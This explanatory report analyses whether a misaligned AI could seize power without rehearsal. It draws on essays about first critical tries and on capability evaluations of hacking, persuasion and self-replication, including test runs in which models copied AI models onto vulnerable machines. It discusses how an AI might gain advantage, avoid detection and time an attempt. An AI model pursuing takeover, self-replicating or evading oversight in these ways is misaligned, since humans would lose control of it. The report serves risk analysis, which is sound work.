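# The missing rehearsal problem: could a misaligned AI seize power without practice?

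## The argument, and the terms needed to judge it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals people want them to. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not accept. Many people in the field worry that a capable enough misaligned AI would attempt a takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse. People disagree widely about how likely a takeover is, partly because they disagree about whether an attempt would work.

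The no-practice argument is one reason for thinking that it would not. AI systems get good at things by doing them over and over and finding out each time how they did. No AI has ever taken power, and none can hold a rehearsal first, a rehearsal being a practice run that resembles the real thing and returns feedback without the full cost of failure. So an AI's first real attempt would be a beginner's attempt. Set out in steps:

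1. AI systems become skilled through very many trials with feedback.
2. An AI cannot try a takeover repeatedly, because a noticed failure ends the series.
3. No record exists of an AI succeeding at one.
4. So a first attempt would probably fail, and fail visibly.

The conclusion claims both that an attempt would probably fail and that people would recognise the failure. The first claim could be true without the second, because an attempt could fail quietly, or people could see the damage and mistake it for an ordinary malfunction. Anyone who hopes that early failures will alert people in time needs both claims to be true. The argument also depends on an unstated premise that nothing can substitute for practice, including what the AI has read and what it has done on related tasks.

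### Who makes the argument

The argument appears to have no standard statement. It turns up in comment threads or as part of a larger case. Perhaps the closest to a developed version is *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, an essay by Richard Juggins, who writes about catastrophic risks from AI on his Substack, Working Through AI. In the discussion of the essay, Juggins distinguishes knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something, and he thinks know-how is what people care about when they talk about intelligence. In his view, theory mostly comes from people trying things and writing down what happened. If a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) wanted to do something radically new, no such notes would exist.

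That is most of the no-practice argument, but Juggins does not draw its conclusion. When a reader took the essay as grounds for worrying less, Juggins disagreed, saying that fallibility makes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) more dangerous because it could destroy people by accident as well as overpower them on purpose. He accepts that an AI might bungle a deliberate plan and leave people alive, but thinks this lowers the risk only a little at first and hardly at all in the long run, since wiping out humans "will not be in the ASI's stretch zone for very long". So someone can accept most of premises 1 and 3 and still expect the reassurance to be short-lived. How long it lasts depends on how far a takeover is beyond what the AI can already do.

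Other sceptics reach a similar conclusion by analogy with software bugs and human blind spots. Every complex program and every person has flaws, they argue, so a general-purpose AI will too. Its makers will fix the flaws that show up in the work they built it for, but they will miss those that would show up only in an attempt to conquer the planet, because nobody builds an AI for that. These sceptics add that the AI couldn't work out every step of such a large plan by calculation, so it would have to experiment, which takes time and may reveal the plan. Their opponents answer that companies will train AI systems in many of the relevant abilities anyway, because running a large organisation takes much the same ones. Lack of practice is one of several flaws covered by the sceptics' argument, so a forecaster who finds that argument persuasive should be careful not to count lack of practice again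 as a separate reason for doubt.

### How AI systems learn

Premise 1 is a claim about training. Developers train a large language model (the kind of program behind today's chatbots) mainly in two ways. One is pretraining, in which the model works through an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is zero if *p* is 1, about 0.7 if *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 if *p* is 0.01. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller.

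In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a checker or a person scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make what the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely and what it did in low-scoring attempts less likely. David Hugh-Jones contrasts this with pretraining in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), an essay on his blog Wyclif's Dust. Pretraining rewards a model for completing "2 + 2 =" with "4" because many people have written that down, while reinforcement learning rewards "4" because it is correct. The difference matters when nobody has written down the answer.

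A takeover is such a case, because there is no text in which an AI explains how it succeeded, and nobody can set the task, score the result and repeat the process a million times. Hugh-Jones is not writing about takeover, but his view of training would support the no-practice argument if it is right. He thinks reinforcement learning needs a lot of task-specific data, which is scarce and expensive compared with ordinary text. He also doubts that tacit knowledge, which people show in practice but cannot fully write down, carries over well from one occupation to another. He therefore expects AI to master fields one at a time, in what he calls a "slow grind".

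His evidence for poor transfer is mostly an analogy with people, who spend years specialising. But he also grants that pretraining made models fairly good at very many tasks that nobody had set them. This makes premise 1 ambiguous. AI systems do learn from very many trials if each guessed word counts as one, but those are not trials of the tasks the models later turn out to be able to do. The argument depends on the narrower claim that skill at a task takes practice at *that* task, which is much easier to dispute.

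Premise 1 also draws on an older impression that machines are slow learners. In technical terms, the impression is that they have low sample efficiency, meaning that they need a lot of experience to reach a given level of skill. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* a program that learned Atari video games from the screen image and the score. It had about 38 days' worth of play at each game, roughly 450 times the two hours or so given to the professional games tester they compared it with, and it still fell well short of the tester on many of the games.

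That comparison is out of date, and it was never quite fair, since the tester had a lifetime of seeing objects move and the program began with nothing. By 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues had a program that reached typical human scores across 26 Atari games after two hours of play per game, so 38 days is not a fixed requirement for machines. The comparison still supports the weaker point that even an efficient learner usually gets some attempts before anyone expects it to do well. If premise 2 is right, a takeover allows none.

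### One try for humanity, one try for the AI

A better-known argument applies the same reasoning to humans instead of the AI. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try". People can learn from mistakes with weak systems because those mistakes won't kill them, but a bad enough mistake with a strong system would leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky also complains that alignment researchers have no textbook from the future to tell them which simple methods really work. According to the no-practice argument, an AI trying to seize power would lack such a textbook too.

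Juggins also gives the human version of the argument in *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, saying that if people build systems able to take over and fail to stop them wanting to, people will not get another chance. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the problem into two periods. Researchers can test an alignment method only Before, while AIs are too weak to be a threat, but the method has to work After, when they are strong enough to be one. The page compares this with Newton's mechanics, which made accurate predictions for centuries but would send a payload off course at close to the speed of light. An AI planning a takeover would face the same gap, because its skills would have been tested on tasks where failure had minor consequences.

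An undertaking is one-shot if a serious failure rules out a second attempt. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with space probes. NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer mission in 1992 and lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test a probe in a centrifuge and a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth would have reproduced eleven months in zero gravity.

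Machine-learning researchers use "one-shot" differently from this report. They say a model does a task "one-shot" if it succeeds after seeing a single example, and "zero-shot" if it succeeds with no training or examples on that task. A first takeover attempt would be zero-shot in their sense and, if premise 2 holds, one-shot in the sense used here.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2026 post distinguished two ideas in the phrase "first critical try". One proposed that a try is critical when trying is likely to prevent further attempts. Another proposed that a try is "first" to the extent that it differs from all earlier tries combined. Premise 2 concerns whether an AI could recover from failure, and premise 3 concerns how new the task is. A rehearsal makes the real attempt less new but doesn't make failure easier to recover from.

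Being unable to recover from a failure does not make the failure likely. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, illustrates this in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) with a bottle of water. The first sip is a critical try with respect to whether the bottle contains deadly poison, but nobody worries, because it almost certainly does not. He also notes that people sometimes get complicated technical things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by first working in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough. He is discussing humanity's prospects, but the point applies equally to an AI's. Premise 2 therefore does little to support the conclusion unless the AI also has a real chance of getting something important wrong.

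Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which an attempt to take over would succeed. He distinguishes four forms of this advantage, depending on whether one AI has it alone or several share it. The first critical try is the first time humans depend on an AI's motives because it could take over if it chose to. He warns that people may not know when that moment has come, and that more such moments may follow.

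These definitions limit how anyone can use the no-practice argument. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage succeeds by definition, so it makes no sense to grant the advantage and then object that the AI has had no practice. The argument has to be that, without practice, AI systems would gain the advantage later than their general ability suggests. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that success is a matter of probability, and that there may be no sharp moment at which an AI gains the advantage, only a series of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last. In that case, the dispute is about how much lack of practice lowers each system's odds.

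The two one-try claims do not contradict each other. One is about whether people can give an AI acceptable motives, and the other is about whether an AI with bad motives can get its way. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought they might conflict, and asked whether the problem of having only one shot also applies to an AI attempting a takeover, in which case its first attempt would probably fail. Someone who accepts both claims expects misaligned AI and a botched first takeover attempt. Yudkowsky's readers mostly accept only the claim about people. Someone who thinks that work on weaker systems will teach people enough about alignment, and that an AI would botch its first attempt anyway, accepts only the claim about the AI. Someone who thinks that lessons from small tasks usually carry over to big ones can reject both.

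The combinations are all consistent, though some need more defending than others. Someone who says that humans will learn plenty from experiments with weak systems, but that an AI will learn almost nothing from smaller tasks, needs to explain the difference. One difference would instead make learning harder for the humans. Carlsmith mentions the worry that AIs may actively work against people's efforts to learn about their motives in low-stakes settings, and an AI practising on smaller tasks does not usually face that kind of resistance.

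Another commenter gave what seems to be the best short reply to the question. War is one-shot for both sides, and one side often wins because it only has to do less badly than the other. In 1940, for example, France had one chance to stop the German army and Germany had one chance to break through. If humans have never rehearsed stopping an AI takeover, the AI's lack of rehearsal has to be weighed against theirs. The commenter was also "very skeptical" that a failed attempt would durably prevent later ones, and if that is right, premise 2 is doubtful.

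### What the reader has to estimate

For a single possible attempt, the chance of a takeover is a product:

P(takeover) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

The first factor is the chance that a misaligned AI exists and tries to seize power. The second is the chance of success given an attempt, and the no-practice argument applies to this one. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster puts the first at 20% and the second at 50%, which gives 10%. If the no-practice argument persuades her to cut the second to 10%, the product falls to 2%. Her 20% stays the same unless she also thinks that an AI aware of its poor odds would hold back. That may well be true, since Carlsmith notes that the likelihood of success affects whether an attempt is worth making. But an AI that holds back may try later, when its odds are better. The second factor should therefore be estimated for the sort of AI that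 would actually make an attempt, at the time it would make it, rather than for the clumsiest system now in use.

Some dangers fall outside both factors. Juggins mainly fears a superintelligence that destroys people by mistake, and lack of practice makes that danger worse. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed to another, in which humans gradually lose meaningful control without any AI or group of AIs gaining a decisive strategic advantage. That scenario involves no first attempt that could fail.

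## Does competence require practice?

Lack of practice lowers an attempt's chance of success only if premise 1 is true in its narrower form, that skill at a task takes practice at that task. Everyday life seems to confirm this, since nobody learns to swim or perform surgery from a book alone. But practice might be the only thing that produces skill, or it might be one of several ways to find out how some part of the world works. In the second case, an AI that found out another way could skip the practice.

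### Rules that follow from the environment

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* that practice is only a way of finding things out. He rejects the assumption that some skills come only from practical experience, which he thinks underlies a group of opinions he often sees together. One is that people cannot align a superintelligent AI without having one to experiment on. Another is that an AI could not make a radically new technology work on its first try, so it would have to run many experiments, giving people many chances to notice and stop it.

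His argument starts from a definition. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, records that in an environment *E*, for someone with a goal *G*, a certain action tends to achieve the goal. To work out the rule, one has to know how the environment behaves and what the goal is. Believers in practice say that one also needs *T*, a set of trials showing what happened when someone took various actions. Ruthenis asks what *T* could add. If *E* already includes how likely each action is to lead to each result, then the best action follows from *E* and *G*, and the trials only repeat what *E* contains. Information theory has a compact way to write this:

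I(*h*; *T* | *E*, *G*) = 0

Someone who already knows the environment *E* and the goal learns nothing more about the best rule *h* from trials. Trials are useful to someone who doesn't know *E* because they help to reveal it.

Ruthenis gives the example of someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe and hears the rules again. She will see at once, without playing random games, that the centre square is a good opening move because it keeps the most options open. The centre does keep the most options open, since four of the board's eight winning lines pass through it, compared with three through each corner and two through each edge square.

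He adds in a footnote that the centre may not be the best opening, and it arguably isn't. Two careful players will draw whatever the opening, but a corner opening is better against a careless opponent, because only one of the eight replies to it avoids a forced loss, compared with four of the eight replies to a centre opening. To discover this, a player has to work through the replies rather than just count lines, which takes more thought but still no games against anyone. A player cannot, however, work out from the rules how careless a particular opponent is.

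The rules of chess fix the best move in every position, but nobody can calculate it from them directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and became stronger than any human by playing tens of millions of games against itself. It needed no human opponents or records of human games, but it did need that practice, which was easy to get because a computer can apply the rules of chess exactly. Ruthenis is right that the rules contain everything needed to play well, but getting from the rules to good play may still take practice in a simulation, and the simulation's accuracy depends on how well its designers know the rules.

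Ruthenis gives two reasons why people overrate practice. We aren't given the rules of most real situations, and trying things is usually the easiest way to work them out. Our habitual responses are also much faster than our deliberate reasoning, which would be too slow to choose muscle movements in a fight. He expects a superintelligent AI to have far more capacity for deliberate reasoning, and so to be able to enter unfamiliar fields without experience. The fight example shows that practice teaches facts and also turns slow reasoning into fast responses. An AI that reasons quickly enough might not need that, but the definition Ruthenis starts from doesn't include time.

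### The pinball table

Commenters on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* mostly attacked the assumption that *E* is already known. One said that believers in practice accept that theory is useful, but think people need some contact with reality, even in deadly fields, to learn what the environment is like. The commenter also complained that Ruthenis gives no example of a major breakthrough in physical engineering made without practical experience. In the commenter's view, pure thought is enough for toy problems, problems that hardly involve the physical world, and problems where people already know what kind of solution will work, but not when a situation is too messy to simulate or the result depends on precise physical details.

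Another commenter gave the example of an AI that is shown a photograph of an unfamiliar pinball table and asked to play its first game like an expert. Small differences in the ball's path grow with each bounce, and a real table has dents and worn bumpers. The commenter said no degree of intelligence would be enough, because the photograph doesn't contain the facts that decide the outcome. But the commenter also thought an AI would not need the thousands of games that a human needs. It could film the ball crossing the surface from a few directions at a few speeds, and test the bumpers in the same way. The commenter concluded that a superintelligent AI could greatly reduce the number of experiments a new technology takes, but not to zero. On this view, the practical question is whether such an AI could compress 500 years of research into 5 weeks or only into 50 years.

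Ruthenis took the point about measurement as agreement, since nobody has to play on the table if sensors can reveal what it is like. He similarly claimed that engineers could, in principle, build a rocket that worked the first time after small-scale experiments, including ones that involved no rockets. He said they build prototypes because that is cheaper.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and their exchange weakens premise 1. Both accept that somebody has to collect information about the particular situation, and that this can take far fewer trials than a human would need. But the no-practice argument works only if the remaining trials are numerous or conspicuous enough to give an AI away. A few attempts at pinball would do that if the table's owner were watching, whereas an AI could study a film of someone else's game without giving itself away.

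Ruthenis also argued that existing data may contain the answers to many hard problems. His example was AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It learned from data that scientists already had, so those data must have been enough to predict the shapes, even though people had not worked out how. He admitted that extending this to other problems is a matter of informal judgement.

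AlphaFold is good evidence that a learner can use other people's experiments in place of its own. It is weaker evidence that a learner can do without practice, because its training data were examples of the task itself. Laboratories had worked out well over 100,000 protein structures, so the program could repeatedly check its predictions against the right answers. Nobody has a comparable set of solved cases for a takeover. Another commenter raised drug development, which is a less favorable comparison. Software that screens molecules has reduced the failure rate of new drugs, but most still fail, many in studies on rats and mice.

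Another objection is that even if the laws of physics constrain everything else, nobody can calculate most real situations from them. People use coarser models instead, and need experiments to build them and find out where they work. As one commenter noted, Newton's mechanics happens to describe the planets very well, but there is no equally simple model of rocket engines, the stock market or global politics. Global politics matters most here, since a takeover would depend on how people and institutions reacted to it.

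The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a related objection in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023). He thinks the success of chess programs has misled people, because chess has simple rules and hides nothing from the players. Thomas Edison, by contrast, tried 1,600 materials in his search for a light-bulb filament. Lee also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people. Much valuable knowledge is still in people's heads and private databases, where an AI cannot read it. An AI could not reason its way to this knowledge, because facts such as which supplier is unreliable do not follow from general laws.

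Lee raised the problem of trial and error with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger of advanced AI widely known. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer has more designs to choose from, and can pick one that works whatever the unknown measurements turn out to be. He compared this with Lego bricks, which click together without anyone having to measure them. Human engineers work around missing facts in this way whenever they add a safety margin. But the designer has to know which facts are uncertain to choose a design that doesn't depend on them. And people, unlike Lego bricks, react when they notice that someone is trying to overpower them.

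### Know-how and the incompetence gap

Juggins has a more basic disagreement with Ruthenis, who treats know-how as a summary of facts about the environment. Juggins thinks know-how comes first and is gained by failing and adjusting. He uses "incompetence gap" for the distance between what an AI will attempt and what it can do reliably. The gap need not close as AI systems improve, because a more capable AI may also attempt harder tasks and keep making mistakes on them.

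Juggins may well be right about where knowledge originally comes from, but that doesn't mean every learner has to repeat the failures. Doctors learned from past deaths which doses of common drugs are fatal, and a student can learn those doses from a table in an afternoon. But the student still has to practise putting a needle into a vein. Some know-how is easy to learn by reading about other people's failures and some is not, so Juggins's argument is strongest for a task that nobody has ever done.

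The incompetence gap also depends on what the AI chooses to attempt. A climber who turns back whenever a route looks doubtful has a smaller gap than an equally good climber who never turns back. Most AI systems attempt whatever users ask of them, so their failures on hard requests show the limits of their abilities but are little evidence of which tasks they would choose themselves. A misaligned AI considering a takeover would choose for itself, so how often it attempted things beyond its ability would depend on how well it could judge that ability.

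### When knowledge and testing were not enough

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky describes NASA's preparation for Mars Observer. NASA had learned from earlier probes and tested the new one on Earth. Its engineers knew the relevant physics exactly, had good quantitative models of how fuels and gases behave, and had spent years planning this one mission. Yudkowsky thinks the mission would have failed much sooner without this preparation. But it was still the first Mars Observer mission, and the engineers did not foresee the leaking valve.

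The case is awkward for Ruthenis. NASA knew the environment in the sense that it understood the chemistry and physics of the leak, but nobody had worked out what those laws implied for a particular valve under particular conditions. Ruthenis could answer that a better reasoner would have worked it out, or would have chosen a design that made the leak harmless. That may be right, but only if the reasoner had thought to worry about that valve.

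A former aerospace engineer in the comments gave figures on first attempts. Up to about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats (very small satellites built from off-the-shelf parts, some of them by university students) either never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%, which the commenter attributed mainly to companies launching many copies of one design and to newcomers buying components that had already flown. About half of the early satellites survived their first days in space, although many of their builders had little experience. But even for cubesats, which are about the easiest things to send into space, much of the improvement came from repetition, including repetition by other people.

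Yudkowsky's other space example is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA had designed to accept software updates from Earth. In November 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. An AI that planned to learn as it went would also risk making an early mistake that removed its chance to learn. Still, one commenter noted that more careful work before launch could have prevented the Viking error. Some first-attempt failures come from carelessness, and a more careful agent could avoid those without practice.

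The Maginot Line, the fortifications France built from 1929 onwards, is an example of experience doing harm. French planners had learned from the First World War and designed defences that would have worked well in it. They left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought a German army would need at least three days to cross it, and more probably a week, which would give them time to move troops into place. In May 1940 the Germans got through quickly enough to break the French defence, and France fell. Yudkowsky says that some war games had suggested an attack through the Ardennes could work, and that French commanders ignored them. He thinks their experience was part of the problem because it gave them confident beliefs that were wrong.

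One commenter, drawing on the military historian Bret Devereaux, objected that the Maginot Line did its job, which was to force the Germans to attack through Belgium, where the French army could meet them. The main battle did take place mostly there. This places the mistake in the wider plan rather than the fortifications. It doesn't change the fact that French commanders had information from the war games pointing to the weakness and trusted their own estimate instead, which matters more here.

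### Does novelty count against the AI too?

Yudkowsky uses these examples to warn people who want to build a superintelligent AI. His post doesn't discuss whether an AI planning a takeover would face the same difficulty. But the difficulty he describes affects anyone, human or not, who tries something new with incomplete knowledge, so an AI should face it too.

A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* replied that a vast difference in intelligence removes the difficulty, just as having only one game of chess doesn't matter when the opponent is a baby. The commenter granted that the language models of the time would certainly face a one-shot problem, because they could not plan reliably far ahead. The person who had asked the question objected that a chess player can check a plan on a computer, but nobody can do that with human society, where reactions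 feed on one another and are often irrational. On this view, the first AI to try would almost certainly not be good enough to predict all of those reactions, and it would have no data from earlier attempts.

The questioner seems to be right about the first AI to try, because it might make its attempt well before it had a large enough advantage to succeed without rehearsal. The chess comparison assumes that the AI already has such an advantage, and nobody disputes that rehearsal would then be unnecessary.

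The reply about war, that each side only has to do less badly than the other, is harder to dismiss. A probe has to satisfy the laws of physics however much trouble its rivals are having, while an army can make serious mistakes and win. A commenter added that a single contest pushes the odds towards 50%. Suppose the stronger side wins each game 70% of the time, and neither side learns between games. Its chance of winning a best-of-five match is

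0.7³ × (1 + 3 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.84

A side that wins 30% of single games wins only about 16% of best-of-five matches. Having only one try therefore helps an AI that is weaker than the people opposing it and hurts one that is stronger. The no-practice argument usually treats it as a handicap for both.

Germany had one try at defeating France in 1940, but its victory is not a clear example of success without rehearsal, because it had practised many parts of the attack. It had invaded Poland the previous September, so its army had recent experience of a similar campaign. Another commenter described how the Germans developed a new explosive and trained glider troops to capture a Belgian fort that guarded an important bridge.

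Yudkowsky's pessimism about humans also rests on their ignorance of how AI systems work, and this problem applies less to an AI trying to overpower people. He compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had plenty of recipes that worked but could not explain why, and contrasts them with NASA's engineers, who understood their materials. The AI would be somewhere in between. People have written far more about how their institutions work than anyone knows about what goes on inside an AI system, but no theory of how those institutions would react to something unprecedented is nearly as reliable as physics. The AI would therefore still face the problem of novelty in Yudkowsky's argument.

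### Why the moon landing worked

Carlsmith's moon-landing example suggests what an AI would need to succeed on a first attempt. Apollo 11 made the first crewed Moon landing in July 1969, but earlier crews had already flown around the Moon and tested the lander in Earth orbit. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 had taken a lander down to about 15 kilometres above the lunar surface and returned safely. Only the last part of the descent, the time on the surface and the take-off were entirely new.

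NASA had tested Mars Observer too, so practising parts is not enough. The difference is that Apollo's practice was closer to the real thing. Its crews rehearsed in space with the same kind of equipment, while Mars Observer's engineers had only tests on Earth. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that if people worry a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, starting with a bomb a tenth of the size doesn't help much, because the small one might be safe for reasons that don't apply to the big one. A small test reduces the risk only if whatever could go wrong at full scale would also show up in the test.

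If everyday work gives an AI practice at tasks that closely resemble the parts of a takeover, its first attempt would be less new than the no-practice argument assumes. That depends on which skills it has practised and how well it handles unfamiliar combinations of them. Yudkowsky cautions against judging from the parts alone. A shoemaker can make many bad shoes before making a good one, but a start-up that sells shoes gets only one chance before its money runs out.

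### Three kinds of missing knowledge

People in these examples failed, or would have failed, because they lacked different things. A useful test of any claim that an AI would fail because it had never done something is to ask what it would be missing:

- **General rules.** These are regularities that hold across many cases, such as the laws of chemistry or the way large organisations usually respond to emergencies. The alchemists lacked them. An AI can learn them from books, from data that others collected or from reasoning, and where the rules are exact it can practise in simulation. Lack of rehearsal is a weak reason to expect failure here.
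- **Particular facts.** These are details of one situation, such as the dents in a pinball table or a leaking valve. Reasoning from general rules will not supply them, but observation may. The no-practice argument is strongest for facts that would come to light only during a real attempt, such as how people would react once they realised what was happening.
- **Judgement of one's own limits.** This is knowing how far to trust one's own plan. The French commanders lacked it. Yudkowsky considers it the most basic skill in any field where failure is expensive, and imagines an aerospace engineer turning down a request to make a virus that confers immortality. An AI could develop this judgement on ordinary tasks, by comparing its predictions of success with what happens.

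If an AI knows that it lacks particular facts, it will probably gather more information or wait. That makes an attempt now less likely but is little evidence of how a later attempt would go. An AI that doesn't realise it lacks those facts is more likely to try too early and fail. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post expects AI systems to share the optimism of the companies that build them, which would make this kind of overconfidence more likely. Anyone who expects a clumsy first attempt is therefore assuming both that the AI lacks something it needs and that it misjudges how much this matters.

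## Which of the skills have been practised

No AI has a track record of taking over, but a takeover would draw on many broad skills, and AI systems have a track record in most of them. Examining the skills one at a time shows how much of a first attempt would be new, and also how well the tests measure each skill.

### Two lists of skills

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) named nine capabilities that developers should test for because they could contribute to a catastrophe. These are hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, getting or building weapons, long-range planning, AI development, situational awareness (such as telling a test from real use) and self-proliferation. Self-proliferation includes self-replication (an AI copying itself to other computers), earning money and renting computing power. They warned that developers could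 produce these skills unintentionally, because general-purpose training yields abilities that nobody foresaw. An AI might not need every skill itself, they added, since people or other AI systems could supply some of them.

They defined an AI as capable of long-range planning if its planning carries over to new settings and does not "rely heavily on trial and error". An AI with this capability therefore doesn't have the handicap that the no-practice argument describes. Someone who accepts the argument should expect AI systems to acquire the other skills on the list well before this one.

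Two advocacy groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, now track progress on the list. In *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* they announced a website that matches the capabilities with public benchmarks (standard tests with scores). In April 2026 the site's *Benchmarks* page had no test for deception, and some of its scores were old. The best score on self-replication, 68%, had not been updated for thirteen months. The two groups acknowledge that some of the tests have not been run on the latest models, and that nobody knows exactly what score would be dangerous.

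TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* claims only that takeover becomes possible once AI systems have the capabilities listed for a scenario. Governments, large companies and criminal gangs have had most of these capabilities for a long time, and none has taken over the world. Shevlane and colleagues noted that even well-funded terrorist groups often fail when they try to cause extreme harm. AI systems might be much more skilled, or run in many more copies, but having every listed capability would still not settle how likely they were to succeed.

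### Hacking

Hacking is probably the most practised of these skills. Companies routinely search their own software for flaws so that they can find them before anyone else does, and a trial on a test machine quickly shows whether an idea works. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems, the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks. By 2025 the figure was about 50%, and one model had completed tasks that normally take ten years of experience. In May 2026 the institute added that the length of the hacking tasks models could finish alone was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

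In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold in its safety rules. OpenAI takes this to mean that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards against harmful use, describing it in *Safety overview* (2026) as the most capable model it has broadly deployed.

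The designation is OpenAI's own judgement, and "with the right tools and access" is a large condition. The designation is also hard to check with public tests. In Axios's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that his company's AI agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that testers were "very far away from measuring" whether a system could do something dangerous in a real environment. Public benchmarks are therefore too easy to show the limits of these systems and too artificial to predict what they could do in practice. The institute's multi-step exercises are somewhat closer to real conditions, and the models of 2025 did much worse on them.

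### Persuasion

Chatbots practise much of persuasion because they spend much of their time explaining things to people and answering their objections. The best evidence of how persuasive they have become comes from four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people argued by text with members of the British public, who weren't told which they were talking to. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The baseline was a neutral chat about something else.

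Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinion 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did. AI models shifted it 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In the last experiment, each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and an AI model raised it by 21.3 pence, although the canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

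This is some evidence against the claim that skill at a task takes practice at that task. The canvassers had far more fundraising experience than the models, which were general-purpose systems following instructions. But the instructions drew on practice, because researchers had found in earlier experiments which strategy worked best. A model could use the results of other people's trials at once, as a few lines of advice. Practice also did little for the 43 debaters who came back for eight hours of coaching, during which they could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by only 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance.

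The models' advantage seems to have come mostly from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Speed and wide knowledge may replace practice in a short text conversation, where the persuader can present many facts quickly, but this doesn't show that they can replace it when someone has to win the trust of colleagues over years.

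The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters in which they had little at stake, and they had no reason to think the other party meant them harm.

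### Self-replication, money and computing power

Nobody is employed to copy an AI without permission, but one of the skills involved, installing software on rented servers, is routine work, and AI agents now do a lot of it. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests split self-replication into smaller tasks in four areas, from getting computing power to keeping a copy running. On eleven of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

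Those numbers come from simplified tasks in closed test environments. Where it can, the UK AI Security Institute uses simulated versions of outside services such as payment companies. The institute concludes that a model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but one that passes them all might still be unable to. At the end of 2025 it thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

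The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at the later stages. This fits the idea that AI agents get their practice from ordinary work, since customers ask them to pay for things and rent servers. The institute also found that people were trusting AI agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets. But buying something with a customer's money is easier than earning the money. In the discussion of TakeOverBench, a commenter from METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, pointed out that people can't really start a viable company with a plan that takes only about a week's work.

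In May 2026 the research group Palisade Research reported, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, that several models had installed working copies of an AI model on vulnerable test machines. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 81% of trials, according to Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*. It installed a smaller model that anyone can download, because its own files are not public. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environment to "soft jelly", since the researchers had planted the weaknesses. He thought the outcome would look much less alarming in a real company with even moderate monitoring. He also noted that malicious software has copied itself between machines for decades, so this part of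 a takeover has a long written record even though AI systems are new to it.

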